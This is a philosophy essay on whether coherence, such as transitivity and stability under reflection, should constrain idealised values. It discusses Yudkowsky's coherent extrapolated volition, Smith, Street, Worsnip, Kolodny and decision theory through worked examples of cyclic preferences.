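# Is coherence of preferences a sound criterion for idealising values?

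## What it means to idealise values, and what coherence requires

To idealise someone's values is to work out what that person would value under better conditions, for instance with fuller information or after longer reflection. Philosophers use idealised values in theories of what is good for a person and of what a person has reason to do, and one well-known proposal about artificial intelligence would have a very powerful machine act on them. Many of these writers also expect the result to be coherent. Roughly, this means that the person's preferences should not be circular or conflict with each other, and that the person should not want to give them up after further thought. It is an open question whether coherence should be a criterion for idealising values or only helps people find their mistakes.

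### Why anyone idealises

People choose in ignorance and in haste, and their choices often clash with one another. Ignorance is the easiest case. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a superintelligent machine should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him, because he wanted box A only for the diamond he thought was in it. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Saying "Fred wants box B" already idealises his wants a little, though hardly anyone notices.

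Philosophers of well-being have a similar reason for taking that step. Subjectivists hold that a thing is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it, but her actual desires are poor candidates. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the examples of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tasted it. The most influential subjectivists therefore look to what the person would want if she were well informed about her options. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, whose test was to ask someone fully acquainted with two options which she prefers for its own sake, moral considerations aside. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and James Griffin, among others, later developed or endorsed such accounts, and Bernard Williams and Michael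 Smith defended comparable accounts of reasons for action.

Idealising can involve more than correcting ignorance. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, collects eight cases that make idealising attractive. In one, a man cares about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. In another, a man pinned under a boulder cannot bring himself to cut off his hand, although on cool reflection he would want himself to do it. In a third, a woman called Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, until she reflects on what she loses by this and settles on a single order. Carlsmith thinks only the robot puppy case is straightforwardly a mistake about how to get what one already wants. In the others, the idealiser has to do something more ambitious, such as siding with some of the person's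 attitudes against others. Francene's case is one of these, so resolving her preferences differs in kind from telling Fred where the diamond is.

The difference matters because the best defence of idealising covers information more easily than coherence. The philosopher David Enoch, whose argument Sobel answers, asks why a subjectivist should idealise at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be nothing to correct. Desires that make things good seem to be like that second watch. Sobel replies that information gives a person an accurate understanding of what each option would be like, and that a subjectivist can consistently grant authority to desires formed with that understanding. This seems a good answer for information. But a person may know exactly what three options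 would be like and still rank them in a circle, so anyone who wants to remove the circle needs a further reason.

Yudkowsky's essay proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which applies idealisation to everyone at once. Under CEV, a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where their extrapolated wishes agree. "Extrapolation" here means the process of idealising people's present values. Yudkowsky's later article on the wiki Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, names three core directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control.

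### The conditions

Coherence, in the sense that matters most here, is how well a person's preferences fit with one another, regardless of whether what they prefer is good. Someone can prefer more toothache to less in every circumstance without being incoherent. The usual conditions for coherence are these.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A comparative attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another | Ann ranks tea above coffee. |
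| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them | For any two drinks on the menu, Ann prefers one or likes both equally. |
| Transitivity | A person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, so she prefers tea to cocoa. |
| Independence | A person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble on A to an otherwise identical gamble on B | Ann prefers a coin toss for tea or nothing to a coin toss for coffee or nothing. |
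| Stability under reflection | After reflecting by their own standards, the person would not revise the values | Ann asks herself why she keeps promises, and still wants to keep them. |

People's preferences can easily fail to be complete, and in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that a person could fill in exactly one way, by learning or thinking more, from gaps she could fill in several ways and gaps she cannot fill at all. Idealisation has an obvious role where more thought would produce a single answer, but it is much less clear what it should do when, for example, a person cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

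Transitivity also comes in stronger and weaker forms. The encyclopedia describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. This breaks transitivity for *indifference*, and the limits of human taste explain it well enough. A preference cycle, in which a person strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, is more troubling.

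These conditions are attractive partly because they allow numbers to represent preferences. If a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, each option can be given a number so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number. Economists call this assignment a utility function. No such assignment exists for someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. With independence and a technical condition called continuity, the numbers can also cover gambles, so that the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

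An observer could check the other conditions from a list of the person's preferences, but stability depends on what the person thinks of those preferences. Yudkowsky holds that every human fails this condition, because everyone has parts of themselves that they would change if they could. In one of his examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. He is actually motivated by hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified at his earlier self if he hated less. Fred's preferences could be transitive and still be unstable.

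### A choice among three jobs

Suppose a woman has three job offers. Job A pays 60,000 dollars a year, and she rates it 8 out of 10 for interest. Job B pays 60,700 dollars and rates 6, and job C pays 61,600 dollars and rates 4. When she compares two jobs, she ignores any pay gap below 1,000 dollars and prefers the more interesting one. If the gap is larger, she prefers the one that pays more.

| Comparison | Pay gap | What decides | She prefers |
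|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 700 dollars | Interest, 8 against 6 | A |
| B with C | 900 dollars | Interest, 6 against 4 | B |
| C with A | 1,600 dollars | Pay, 61,600 against 60,000 | C |

She has a definite preference in every pair, so her preferences are complete, but they form a cycle because she ignores the gaps of 700 and 900 dollars but not the 1,600-dollar gap they add up to.

The figures are invented, but psychologists have studied the rule. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates' IQ scores differ by three points or less, the employer chooses the more experienced one. The job chooser lacks this excuse because a salary figure contains no noise. She would have to say that a few hundred dollars a year make no difference to her life,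 which is believable.

Tversky also produced such cycles in the laboratory. He screened 18 students for signs of the pattern and asked the eight who showed them to choose repeatedly between gambles in which a better chance of winning went with a smaller prize. Six of the eight chose in cycles, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. In a second experiment, students chose between applicants to a college. One student, on seeing his own intransitive choices, said he must have made a mistake somewhere. When he heard the rule that would explain his choices, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

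Early replications supported Tversky's findings, according to Ranyard and Taylor in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, but later work cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined his data and those of more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking. The job example does not depend on that dispute, because it requires only that someone could choose by this rule, which seems possible.

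More facts may not settle what she really values. Suppose she spends a month in each office, learns just what all three jobs are like, and still compares them as before. Mill's test then implies that A is better for her than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so it doesn't identify the best job for her. Perhaps she cares about interest more than her rule allows, and 1,600 dollars should never have decided the last comparison. Perhaps she cares about pay and has been careless with small sums. Or perhaps she has no ranking of the three, only a way of comparing jobs two at a time. In practice, she may also be open to a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her with the job she started with and less money.

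### Two senses of "coherent"

The job chooser lacks coherence in the sense that their own preferences don't fit together. In CEV's name, however, "coherent" refers to strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions. Yudkowsky calls a single person's self-contradiction "muddle", as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain bitterly if they didn't.

Preferences can be coherent in either sense without being coherent in the other. If everyone on Earth chose jobs by the rule above, they would agree about every pair, but each of them would have a cycle. Two people with flawless utility functions may want opposite things. The second sense applies even to one person, because different ways of extrapolating her may give different results. Yudkowsky, on the Alignment Forum's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains that the word "coherent" does not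 imply that an extrapolated volition is necessarily coherent. He says that an AI working from even a single extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts and keep options open elsewhere.

In the 2004 scheme, how well a person's wishes fit together still affects how much each wish counts. Yudkowsky looks for agreement between volitions that are unmuddled on the point in question, and muddled opposition counts for less than clear opposition. But muddle does not disqualify anyone. Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Someone who wanted to help could give them the topping they would pick if offered all three, or the one they would enjoy most, or could work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. Yudkowsky says it would be unhelpful to refuse to deal with the person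 because their preferences do not form a coherent utility function. Despite its name, CEV therefore gives little support to the view that every individual's idealised values must be coherent.

From here on, "coherence" without qualification means fit among one person's preferences.

### What a defender of coherence might be claiming

Coherence may be *necessary* for idealisation, meaning that no incoherent set of values counts as idealised. If so, the job chooser's idealised values do not contain her cycle, and any process of reflection that leaves the cycle in place has either failed or not finished. This fits a strong tradition, especially in economics, that treats transitivity as a precondition of rationality. Carlsmith asks why coherence should have such force. A wish for consistency is one of the things a person cares about, and it is not clear why it should eliminate her other concerns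 outright instead of being weighed along with them. He suspects there is more to say in favour of coherence, but does not try to say it there.

The much bolder claim that coherence is *sufficient* to make a set of values idealised cannot be right without qualification. A hypnotist could make the job chooser prefer jobs in alphabetical order, and her new ranking would be transitive and complete but have nothing to do with what she valued. A more careful version would add that the values must develop from her own and rest on good information. Even then, as Carlsmith concedes, there could be ideally coherent agents who seek to maximise suffering and make no mistake by their own standards. Some readers will take that as a refutation, while others will reply that the theory only concerns what is valuable *relative to* a given agent.

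If coherence is a *constitutive condition*, it is part of what it is to be an idealised value. This is a stronger claim than that idealised values must be coherent. Everyone who reflects long enough might become coherent simply because well-informed people want to stop losing money, in which case coherence would be a reliable by-product of idealisation and not part of its nature. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended a similar constitutive claim about preference in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked what it could mean to measure length with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive, and said that we must likewise interpret "preferred to" so that it comes out transitive. Taken at full strength, this claim is too strong for an idealiser, because if nobody can have cyclic preferences, the job chooser has no cycle to remove. Someone who wants coherence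 to be constitutive of *idealised* values in particular needs an argument that allows ordinary preferences to be incoherent.

Finally, coherence may be only a *heuristic*, a rule that usually helps to reach some further aim and can be set aside when it doesn't. A cycle is then a sign that something may have gone wrong. The job chooser who notices hers has good reason to look again, and she may well find that she never added up the small gaps. Correcting that oversight removes the cycle. Someone who thinks coherence is necessary would also have told her to look again, so the disagreement can go unnoticed until she has done so, found nothing to correct, and still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If coherence is only a heuristic, she may leave those preferences as they are.

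## The view that idealised values must be coherent

Anyone who thinks that idealised values *must* be coherent has to explain what is still wrong with the job chooser's three preferences after she has reconsidered and kept them. The existing explanations start from different premises, and not all of them apply to her cycle.

### Smith on desires that justify one another

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. The fully rational self is an adviser, not a model to copy. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's 1995 article "Internal Reasons", explains that a tense man may be incapable of doing what a calmer version of himself would do, so he had better ask what that calmer self would want him to do given his hang-ups. In *Ethics and the A Priori* (2004), Smith describes the adviser's set of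 desires as "maximally coherent".

Smith treats seeking coherence as part of deliberating correctly. On his view, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Hills (2008) recounts in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that Smith found these conditions in the work of Bernard Williams, but thought Williams had left out part of what good deliberation involves. People who deliberate well also try to find out whether their desires as a whole are "systematically justifiable", and try to make them so.

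Suppose a man wants to visit his sick aunt, drive an elderly neighbour to the clinic, and send money after a flood, each for its own sake. He can ask whether some more general desire would make sense of all three. A desire that people in trouble get help would do so, even if he has never had it. He then compares his present desires with the set he would have if he added the general one. If the larger set is more coherent and unified, Smith thinks that it is rationally preferable and that the man would be more rational if he had it.

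The general desire can then justify adding or dropping specific ones. Suppose the man sees a stranger faint at a bus stop and feels no wish to help. His new desire justifies adding a specific desire to help this stranger. He also has an old wish to see a former colleague fail. Nothing more general supports that wish and the new desire counts against it, so he has grounds to drop it. Smith expects people to tend to discard such ad hoc desires when they cannot fit them into a system. Over many rounds, a person's desires could change wholesale, because systematic reasoning, in a phrase that Overton quotes, "creates new underived desires and destroys old".

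Smith models this account on belief. A theory that explains many observations together is usually more satisfying than a list of separate explanations, and he thinks something similar holds for desires. He calls coherence and unity "partially constitutive" of a systematically justified set of desires, so they are constitutive conditions in the sense introduced earlier, not just signs that deliberation has gone well.

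Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, gives a further reason to think that desires face this pressure. When people reason about basic moral principles, they revise their judgements to make them more general, coherent and unified. Non-cognitivists hold that such judgements express desires, so they must accept that those desires face the same pressure. Smith rejects non-cognitivism but agrees that desires face this pressure.

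This argument makes the boldest claim about desires of all the arguments for coherence, because it covers even desires a person has for their own sake. It also raises the obvious question of why anyone should want their desires to form a system. Hills distinguishes two meanings of "systematic". One is avoiding conflict, and Williams's simpler account already lets a person handle conflicts by weighing desires or satisfying them at different times. The other is bringing specific desires under general ones, and Hills denies that rationality requires this. Someone might like greyhounds for their strength, poodles for their elegance and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. She could generalise to a love of dogs, and would then have a reason to like Scottish terriers. But if she keeps her three likings as they are and dislikes terriers, it is hard to see what mistake she has made.

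Overton similarly argues that one state of mind can be more unified than another without the person being obliged to move to it, and that many different states might do equally well. The comparison with belief is meant to show why greater unity would be required, but it's weakest here. Unified beliefs matter largely because beliefs aim at truth, and Smith himself grants that it isn't obvious what plays this part for intrinsic desires, which are neither true nor false. In the book he appealed to the idea that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) disputed this, and Smith now concedes he failed to establish it. He still holds that *some* intrinsic desires face rational pressure to cohere, but this is much weaker than the claim that a person's whole set of desires must be coherent before it counts as idealised.

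The job chooser also raises a second difficulty. The rule by which she compares jobs is already a general one, and it justifies every one of her preferences, so if unity is what matters, her present set is in good order. Adding a general desire to trade pay against interest at a fixed rate would look like systematic justification, and it would remove the cycle, but no fixed rate justifies all three preferences. If a point of interest is worth 500 dollars to her, A comes out above B and B above C, and she has to give up her preference for C over A. At 300 dollars a point, C beats B and B beats A, so she keeps only her preference for C over A. To rule out the cycle, Smith would have to show that it is incoherent in some way that a general rule cannot repair.

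### Street on reasons from within a standpoint

The philosopher Sharon Street gives coherence a more basic role. *Aligning with the Good* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2015) summarises her view, Humean constructivism, as holding that there are no facts about a person's reasons independent of what she values. Something is a reason for her if and only if her judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her own evaluative judgements. Suppose a man thinks that his desire to dance is a reason to go to a party, but also judges that dancing is worthless. The second judgement undermines the first, so his desire gives him no reason to go as long as he judges dancing worthless.

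He might instead decide that he was wrong to think dancing worthless. He can question any part of his outlook, but only by relying on the parts he isn't questioning at the time. Mitchell-Yellin compares this to Neurath's boat, which its sailors must repair plank by plank while at sea. The reasons a person ends up with depend on the judgements she starts with, however unusual they are.

Street's view offers a reply to Carlsmith's worry that consistency is only one of the things a person cares about, to be weighed along with the rest. Street holds that a consideration is a reason for someone because it fits with the rest of that person's outlook, since there is nothing outside the outlook for a judgement to match. A person's reasons are whatever follows from her values, so it would be very odd to treat following from them as one more value to weigh against the others. This reply should appeal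 to anyone who thinks that value depends on people's attitudes.

How much coherence demands depends on what a standpoint contains. If it contains judgements about what is worthwhile, then scrutiny mainly means checking them against one another, much as one checks beliefs. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that other things also shape a standpoint. A parent's love for her children guides her deliberation, yet she doesn't think strangers make a mistake by not loving them as she does. Mitchell-Yellin replies on Street's behalf by distinguishing what a person judges valuable from what she values. He judges a life of meditation on a mountaintop worthwhile, for example, but he isn't moved to live it or sad to miss it. A standpoint can then consist of the evaluative judgements that go with what a person values, so it no longer excludes the parent's love.

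The reply helps Street, but it weakens the case for transitivity. Mitchell-Yellin suggests that the basic judgements in a standpoint have the form "this is worthwhile", and that comparisons between worthwhile things come later. Judgements of that form cannot form a cycle. The job chooser can consistently think that interesting work is worthwhile and that money is too. Her cycle appears only when she compares jobs, and it fails scrutiny only if something else in her outlook counts against it. She may believe that one of the three jobs must be best for her, or that small sums matter because they add up. Many people do believe such things, and on Street's account they would then have to give something up. If the job chooser believes neither, it is not clear that her standpoint rules out the cycle.

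Constructivism makes a strong case for coherence among a person's judgements about reasons. That case applies to her desires and preferences only insofar as those judgements bear on them.

### What makes attitudes incoherent

So neither Smith nor Street settles whether the cycle itself is a fault. Settling that requires a general account of incoherence, and Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* offers one. On this account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one of them under "full transparency". Full transparency means that the person knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, with no self-deception and no part of her mind closed off from the rest.

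In Worsnip's example, a philosopher with a free Saturday prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can write it in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching old television, because choosing television would be callous. And he prefers television to the article, because he is tired and nobody is morally required to write articles. He can easily hold all three preferences as long as he considers the options in pairs. But if he compared all three options together and sincerely announced his preferences, it would sound like a joke. Worsnip thinks the philosopher would feel pressure to resolve them, and that if he did not, they would be only "pro tanto" desires, which favour an option in some respect, rather than all-things-considered preferences.

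Worsnip's account gives idealisers the link they lacked between idealisation and coherence. Unlike Davidson, Worsnip allows that people often have cyclic preferences, because they seldom consider all the comparisons together. Most accounts of idealisation include better self-knowledge, so the idealised person will see her preferences clearly. On Worsnip's account, she will then find a cycle at least hard to sustain.

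The job chooser, however, has seen her incoherence clearly and says that she still has it. Worsnip replies that reports like hers do not settle the matter, because any theory of what it takes to have a certain attitude implies that some people misdescribe their own attitudes. That is fair, but it doesn't help the idealiser much. If Worsnip is right, the job chooser has no overall preferences among the jobs, only a desire for A over B in one respect, for B over C in the same respect, and for C over A in another. Those desires still conflict, and she still has no ranking of the jobs.

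Worsnip's account also treats intentions more strictly than desires. It would make no sense for someone to say that she intends to tell a friend some bad news, that she must phone today to do it, and that she has no intention of phoning. It would make sense if she said only that she *wishes* to tell her friend. For Worsnip, this difference is part of what separates intending from wishing. He also leaves open whether anyone has reason to be coherent, and points out that Victorian etiquette had real requirements with no authority in themselves. So even if a cycle of preferences is incoherent, it doesn't follow that an idealiser should remove it.

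*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) argues that Worsnip's account stops too soon. People who notice that they hold contradictory beliefs reason their way out because they see that the beliefs cannot both be true; they do not simply find that one has gone. The paper therefore defines coherence in terms of whether attitudes can be satisfied together. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the person carries it out. A set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which all of them are satisfied and the person still has exactly those attitudes. The second condition covers cases where a person is incoherent because she lacks an attitude. Suppose someone intends to bake a cake and believes she will not do so unless she now intends to buy eggs, but has no such intention. Her belief and intention can both be satisfied only if she also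 intends to buy eggs, and she would then have a different set of attitudes, so her current set is incoherent.

*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* applies this to preferences by assuming that preferring one thing to another involves believing it is better. Someone with cyclic preferences then considers A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If any two are equally good, the belief that ranks one above the other is false. If no two are equally good, the three can be ordered from best to worst in six ways, each of which makes at least one of the beliefs false. So no possible world satisfies all three preferences.

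This is the clearest explanation of what might be wrong with a cycle. It relies on beliefs, as the paper acknowledges when it concludes that transitivity is not a purely practical requirement. The job chooser could reply that she prefers A to B without believing that A is better. She could also ask why there are only six possibilities, since the argument reaches that number by assuming that "better than" cannot itself go round in a circle.

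That assumption is especially awkward for anyone who idealises values to find out what is good for a person. If A is better for her than B *because* her idealised self prefers it, her idealised preferences are like the watch whose reading makes it the correct time. A cycle in them would then produce a cycle in what is better for her, and all three of her beliefs would be true. One can block this by ruling that idealised preferences contain no cycles, but that is the claim the argument was supposed to support. People who believe in facts about value that do not depend on anyone's preferences avoid this problem, but subjectivists, who have the most use for idealisation, do not.

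Ordinary conflicts of desire need not be incoherent. A guest at a party may want to leave because he has to get up early, and want to stay because he is having fun. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* explains that he wants to leave as a means to being rested and to stay as a means to having fun, and in some possible world he gets both rest and fun. He would be incoherent if he wanted rest *more than* fun and fun *more than* rest, or if he wanted, all things considered, both to stay and to leave. This seems right, but it means that most conflicts among a person's values are coherent on this account, and incoherence can arise only when she tries to give an overall verdict.

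Joint satisfiability is also more lenient about transitivity than it first appears. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but has no attitude about A and C. She violates transitivity, which requires her to prefer A to C. Yet there is a possible world in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and she has never formed a view about A and C. The paper treats beliefs in the same way. Someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, but does not believe q is incoherent only if she also cares whether q. Joint satisfiability therefore rules out cycles but does not by itself require full transitivity, let alone completeness.

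The account also causes trouble for Smith. He holds that a coherent person will want to do whatever she believes she would want to do if her desires were maximally coherent. But her belief could be true while she lacked the desire, so the belief and the lack of desire are jointly satisfiable. The nearest familiar case is akrasia, in which someone believes that she ought to do something but does not intend to do it. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* suggests that akrasia may not be incoherent at all. Worsnip calls it a milder form of incoherence, because people can see quite clearly what they ought to do and still not do it. Smith's link between belief and desire may therefore need support besides coherence.

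### The need for a ranking

Another argument concerns whoever has to act for the job chooser, rather than what is wrong with her. Suppose she is in hospital and a trustee must accept one of the three jobs on her behalf. Whichever he accepts, she prefers another. If her preferences formed a ranking, he could take the top job. Often he will also need to know how much risk she would accept, for instance whether she would take a chance of getting A if she might end up with C instead.

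The standard result about such choices comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Given a finite set of outcomes, a lottery is any assignment to them of probabilities that add up to 1, so a certain outcome is also a lottery. The notation L ≽ M means that the person prefers L to M or is indifferent between them, and L ~ M means that she is indifferent. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The four axioms are as follows.

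| Axiom | What it requires, for all lotteries L, M and N |
|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both). |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. |
| Independence | For every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. |

By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for L as for M. The expected value of u for a lottery is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the outcomes x₁ to xₙ. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so the functions that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form au + b, where a > 0.

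Suppose the job chooser gives up her preference for C over A and comes to satisfy the axioms. She now ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C. If u(A) is 1 and u(C) is 0, then u(B) is 0.4. The trustee can accept B today or hold out for a 50 per cent chance of A, getting C otherwise. Holding out has an expected utility of 0.5, more than the 0.4 from B, so he should hold out. He could not have worked this out from her earlier cyclic preferences.

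The theorem shows which preferences a function of this kind can represent, but it is not an argument for being coherent. No such function can represent the job chooser's cycle, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have preferences that one can represent. The theorem also doesn't show that the numbers measure how strongly she desires each job. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* does treat utilities as measures of desire, but it adopts this interpretation of decision theory at the outset. A reason to obey the axioms has to come from elsewhere, and the usual candidate is the money pump.

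The trustee also needs much less than the axioms demand. If her preferences among the finitely many jobs available contain no cycle, there is at least one job to which she prefers no other. He can find one by starting with any job and repeatedly moving to one she prefers until he can go no further, because without a cycle he never returns to a job he has left. This works even if she has no preference between some of the jobs. He needs the rest of the axioms only if he wants her preferences to settle every choice between risks.

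Kim argues for a similar limit on what decision theorists can ask of people themselves. Many decision theorists assume that a person brings one standing set of preferences to every choice. Kim cites an experiment in which students considered a job with a salary of 31,500 dollars and 15 days of holiday, and another with 36,500 dollars and 5 days. When asked to choose, most took the job with the higher salary. When asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as good as the first job, most named a figure above 36,500 dollars, which implies that they preferred the job with the longer holiday. Kim concludes that if people build their preferences partly in response to the question, coherence within one decision does not automatically extend to all their decisions.

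One could still demand that a person's preferences fit together across every possible decision. Kim objects that the person would then have to consider complete descriptions of how the world might be, which no human being can grasp. It would be like demanding a transitive ranking of alarm sounds that only dogs can hear. An idealiser may correctly answer that idealised people need not share our limits. But the practical argument was about what a trustee has to do, and no trustee faces every possible decision.

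He does need a coherent *plan*. He can't accept A and also turn it down in favour of C, and he can't intend both while knowing that he must choose. These are requirements on his own intentions. He could meet them by drawing lots among the three jobs and accepting the one drawn, even though her preferences would still be circular.

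## The view that coherence is only a heuristic

If coherence is only a heuristic, a preference cycle is not a fault in itself. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why incoherence is still good evidence that someone has made a mistake.

### Clashing attitudes and missing reasons

Niko Kolodny developed the best-known explanation in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) and "How Does Coherence Matter?" (2007). Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves at nine and also believes that it doesn't. Her evidence can't support both beliefs, so she holds at least one of them without sufficient reason. If she followed her evidence, she would drop that belief and become consistent without aiming to. Kolodny therefore conjectures that there is no separate requirement to be consistent, and that the contradiction is only a sign of the traveller's actual fault, which is holding the unsupported belief.

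Consistency also doesn't guarantee anything worth having. As Daoust recounts, Kolodny thinks what matters is having beliefs that are true, or likely on the evidence, and a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false. The traveller could become consistent by dropping her true belief and keeping the false one, but she would then miss her train.

In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a general version of the idea, on which a combination of attitudes is incoherent if at least one of them must lack adequate support, whatever the person's situation. This explains how people can spot incoherence even when they disagree about everything else. In one of their examples, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but both can see that he has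 made a mistake.

Kolodny also has to explain why coherence seems to bind people if it has no force of its own. His answer, the Transparency Account, is that the pressure people feel comes from the reasons they believe they have. For example, someone who does not intend to see a doctor will feel pressure to go if she thinks she has good reason to. *The Real Myth of Coherence* points out that Kolodny does accept requirements to keep one's attitudes in line with such beliefs, and denies only that people always have reason to comply with them. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that the Transparency Account fails and that rationality has real normative force.

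Critics most often reply with cases in which each attitude is acceptable on its own. Suppose your reasons permit but don't require you to go to the supermarket, and your evidence indicates that you would have to cycle there. You could then intend to go, believe that you must cycle to get there, and not intend to cycle. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that each of these seems permissible, but the combination seems irrational. If so, incoherence doesn't always mean that one of the attitudes lacks support, and its irrationality needs another explanation.

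Preferences seem even more open to cases of this kind. Someone choosing between a week in Lisbon, Oslo or Crete might have reasons that permit her to prefer either option in any pair. If she prefers Lisbon to Oslo, Oslo to Crete, and Crete to Lisbon, she has sufficient reason for each preference, so the cycle doesn't result from a mistake.

Kolodny and others have answered the supermarket case, but their answers suit intentions better than preferences. Kolodny has suggested that adopting an intention can change a person's reasons, so that once you intend to shop, you have to get on your bike. Kiesewetter argues that having intentions you won't carry out tends to waste resources. But preferring Lisbon to Oslo doesn't commit anyone to a trip, and it wastes nothing unless they start booking and cancelling flights. Someone who thinks coherence is a heuristic should probably accept that the holiday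 cycle is harmless. That is easier to accept than the claim that the supermarket case is harmless, because a person who won't take the necessary means will fail at something she has set out to do.

One can also defend coherence on a "wide-scope" reading, where the requirement only forbids holding conflicting attitudes together and leaves open which one to drop. Suppose income taxes are legitimate, but Ravi resolves his contradiction by deciding that they are not. If coherence matters in itself, he has improved in at least one respect. But if it is only a heuristic, he is still mistaken and has lost the sign of his mistake. An idealiser wants to know what Ravi would think about tax under better conditions, and his new consistency seems no help with that.

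Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, object that on most accounts attitudes are coherent whenever they are not incoherent, so that random, unrelated attitudes qualify. They think coherent attitudes support one another. Smith had this kind of support in mind when he asked for desires that form a system, so Kolodny's argument, which concerns clashing attitudes, doesn't fully answer him. But Smith would still have to show that people are at fault when their desires lack such support.

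### When coherence costs accuracy

Whether we call coherence a requirement or a by-product of better judgement would hardly matter if better judgement always brought coherence. But Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that people with limited time and mental capacity often have to choose between accuracy and coherence.

His main example is buying a car. A strict buyer lists the features she cares about in order of importance, say automatic transmission, then price, then safety. She compares cars on the first feature and moves to the next only to break a tie. Because prices are rarely exactly equal, she nearly always buys the cheapest automatic, however unsafe it is. A more flexible buyer uses the same list but, like the job chooser, ignores price differences below 1,000 dollars. She also ignores safety differences of one star or less. Both consider these three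 automatic cars.

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19,000 dollars | 4 stars |
| B | 18,600 dollars | 2.5 stars |
| C | 17,800 dollars | 1 star |

The strict buyer ranks C first, B second and A last, which is a transitive ranking. The flexible buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because those price gaps are small enough to ignore and the safety gaps are not. But C is 1,200 dollars cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A, which makes her preferences cyclic.

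Thorstad reports that researchers widely regard the flexible rule as the better one. Whether it is better in this case depends on how much the buyer values safety. Suppose that, with unlimited time to think, she would pay 600 dollars for each extra star. The right order for her is then A, B, C. The flexible rule gets two of the three comparisons right and the strict rule gets none, so the cyclic preferences are closer to what she wants than the coherent ranking. If she would pay only 200 dollars per star, the right order is C, B, A. The strict rule then gets all three comparisons right, while the flexible rule is right only about C and A. Both cases are consistent with Thorstad's claim, which is only that accuracy and coherence *often* conflict.

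The same conflict can arise over plain facts. To judge which of two cities is larger, people can check clues in order of reliability, such as whether each city has an airport or is a national capital. They can stop at the first clue that favours one city, but then a single misleading clue may determine the answer. They could naturally improve on this by continuing until one city is two clues ahead, but Thorstad shows that this can produce a cycle. The table gives the city each clue favours in his example.

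| Clue | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | C | C |
| 2 | B | B | C |
| 3 | A | B | Already decided |
| 4 | A | B | Already decided |
| 5 | A | Already decided | Already decided |
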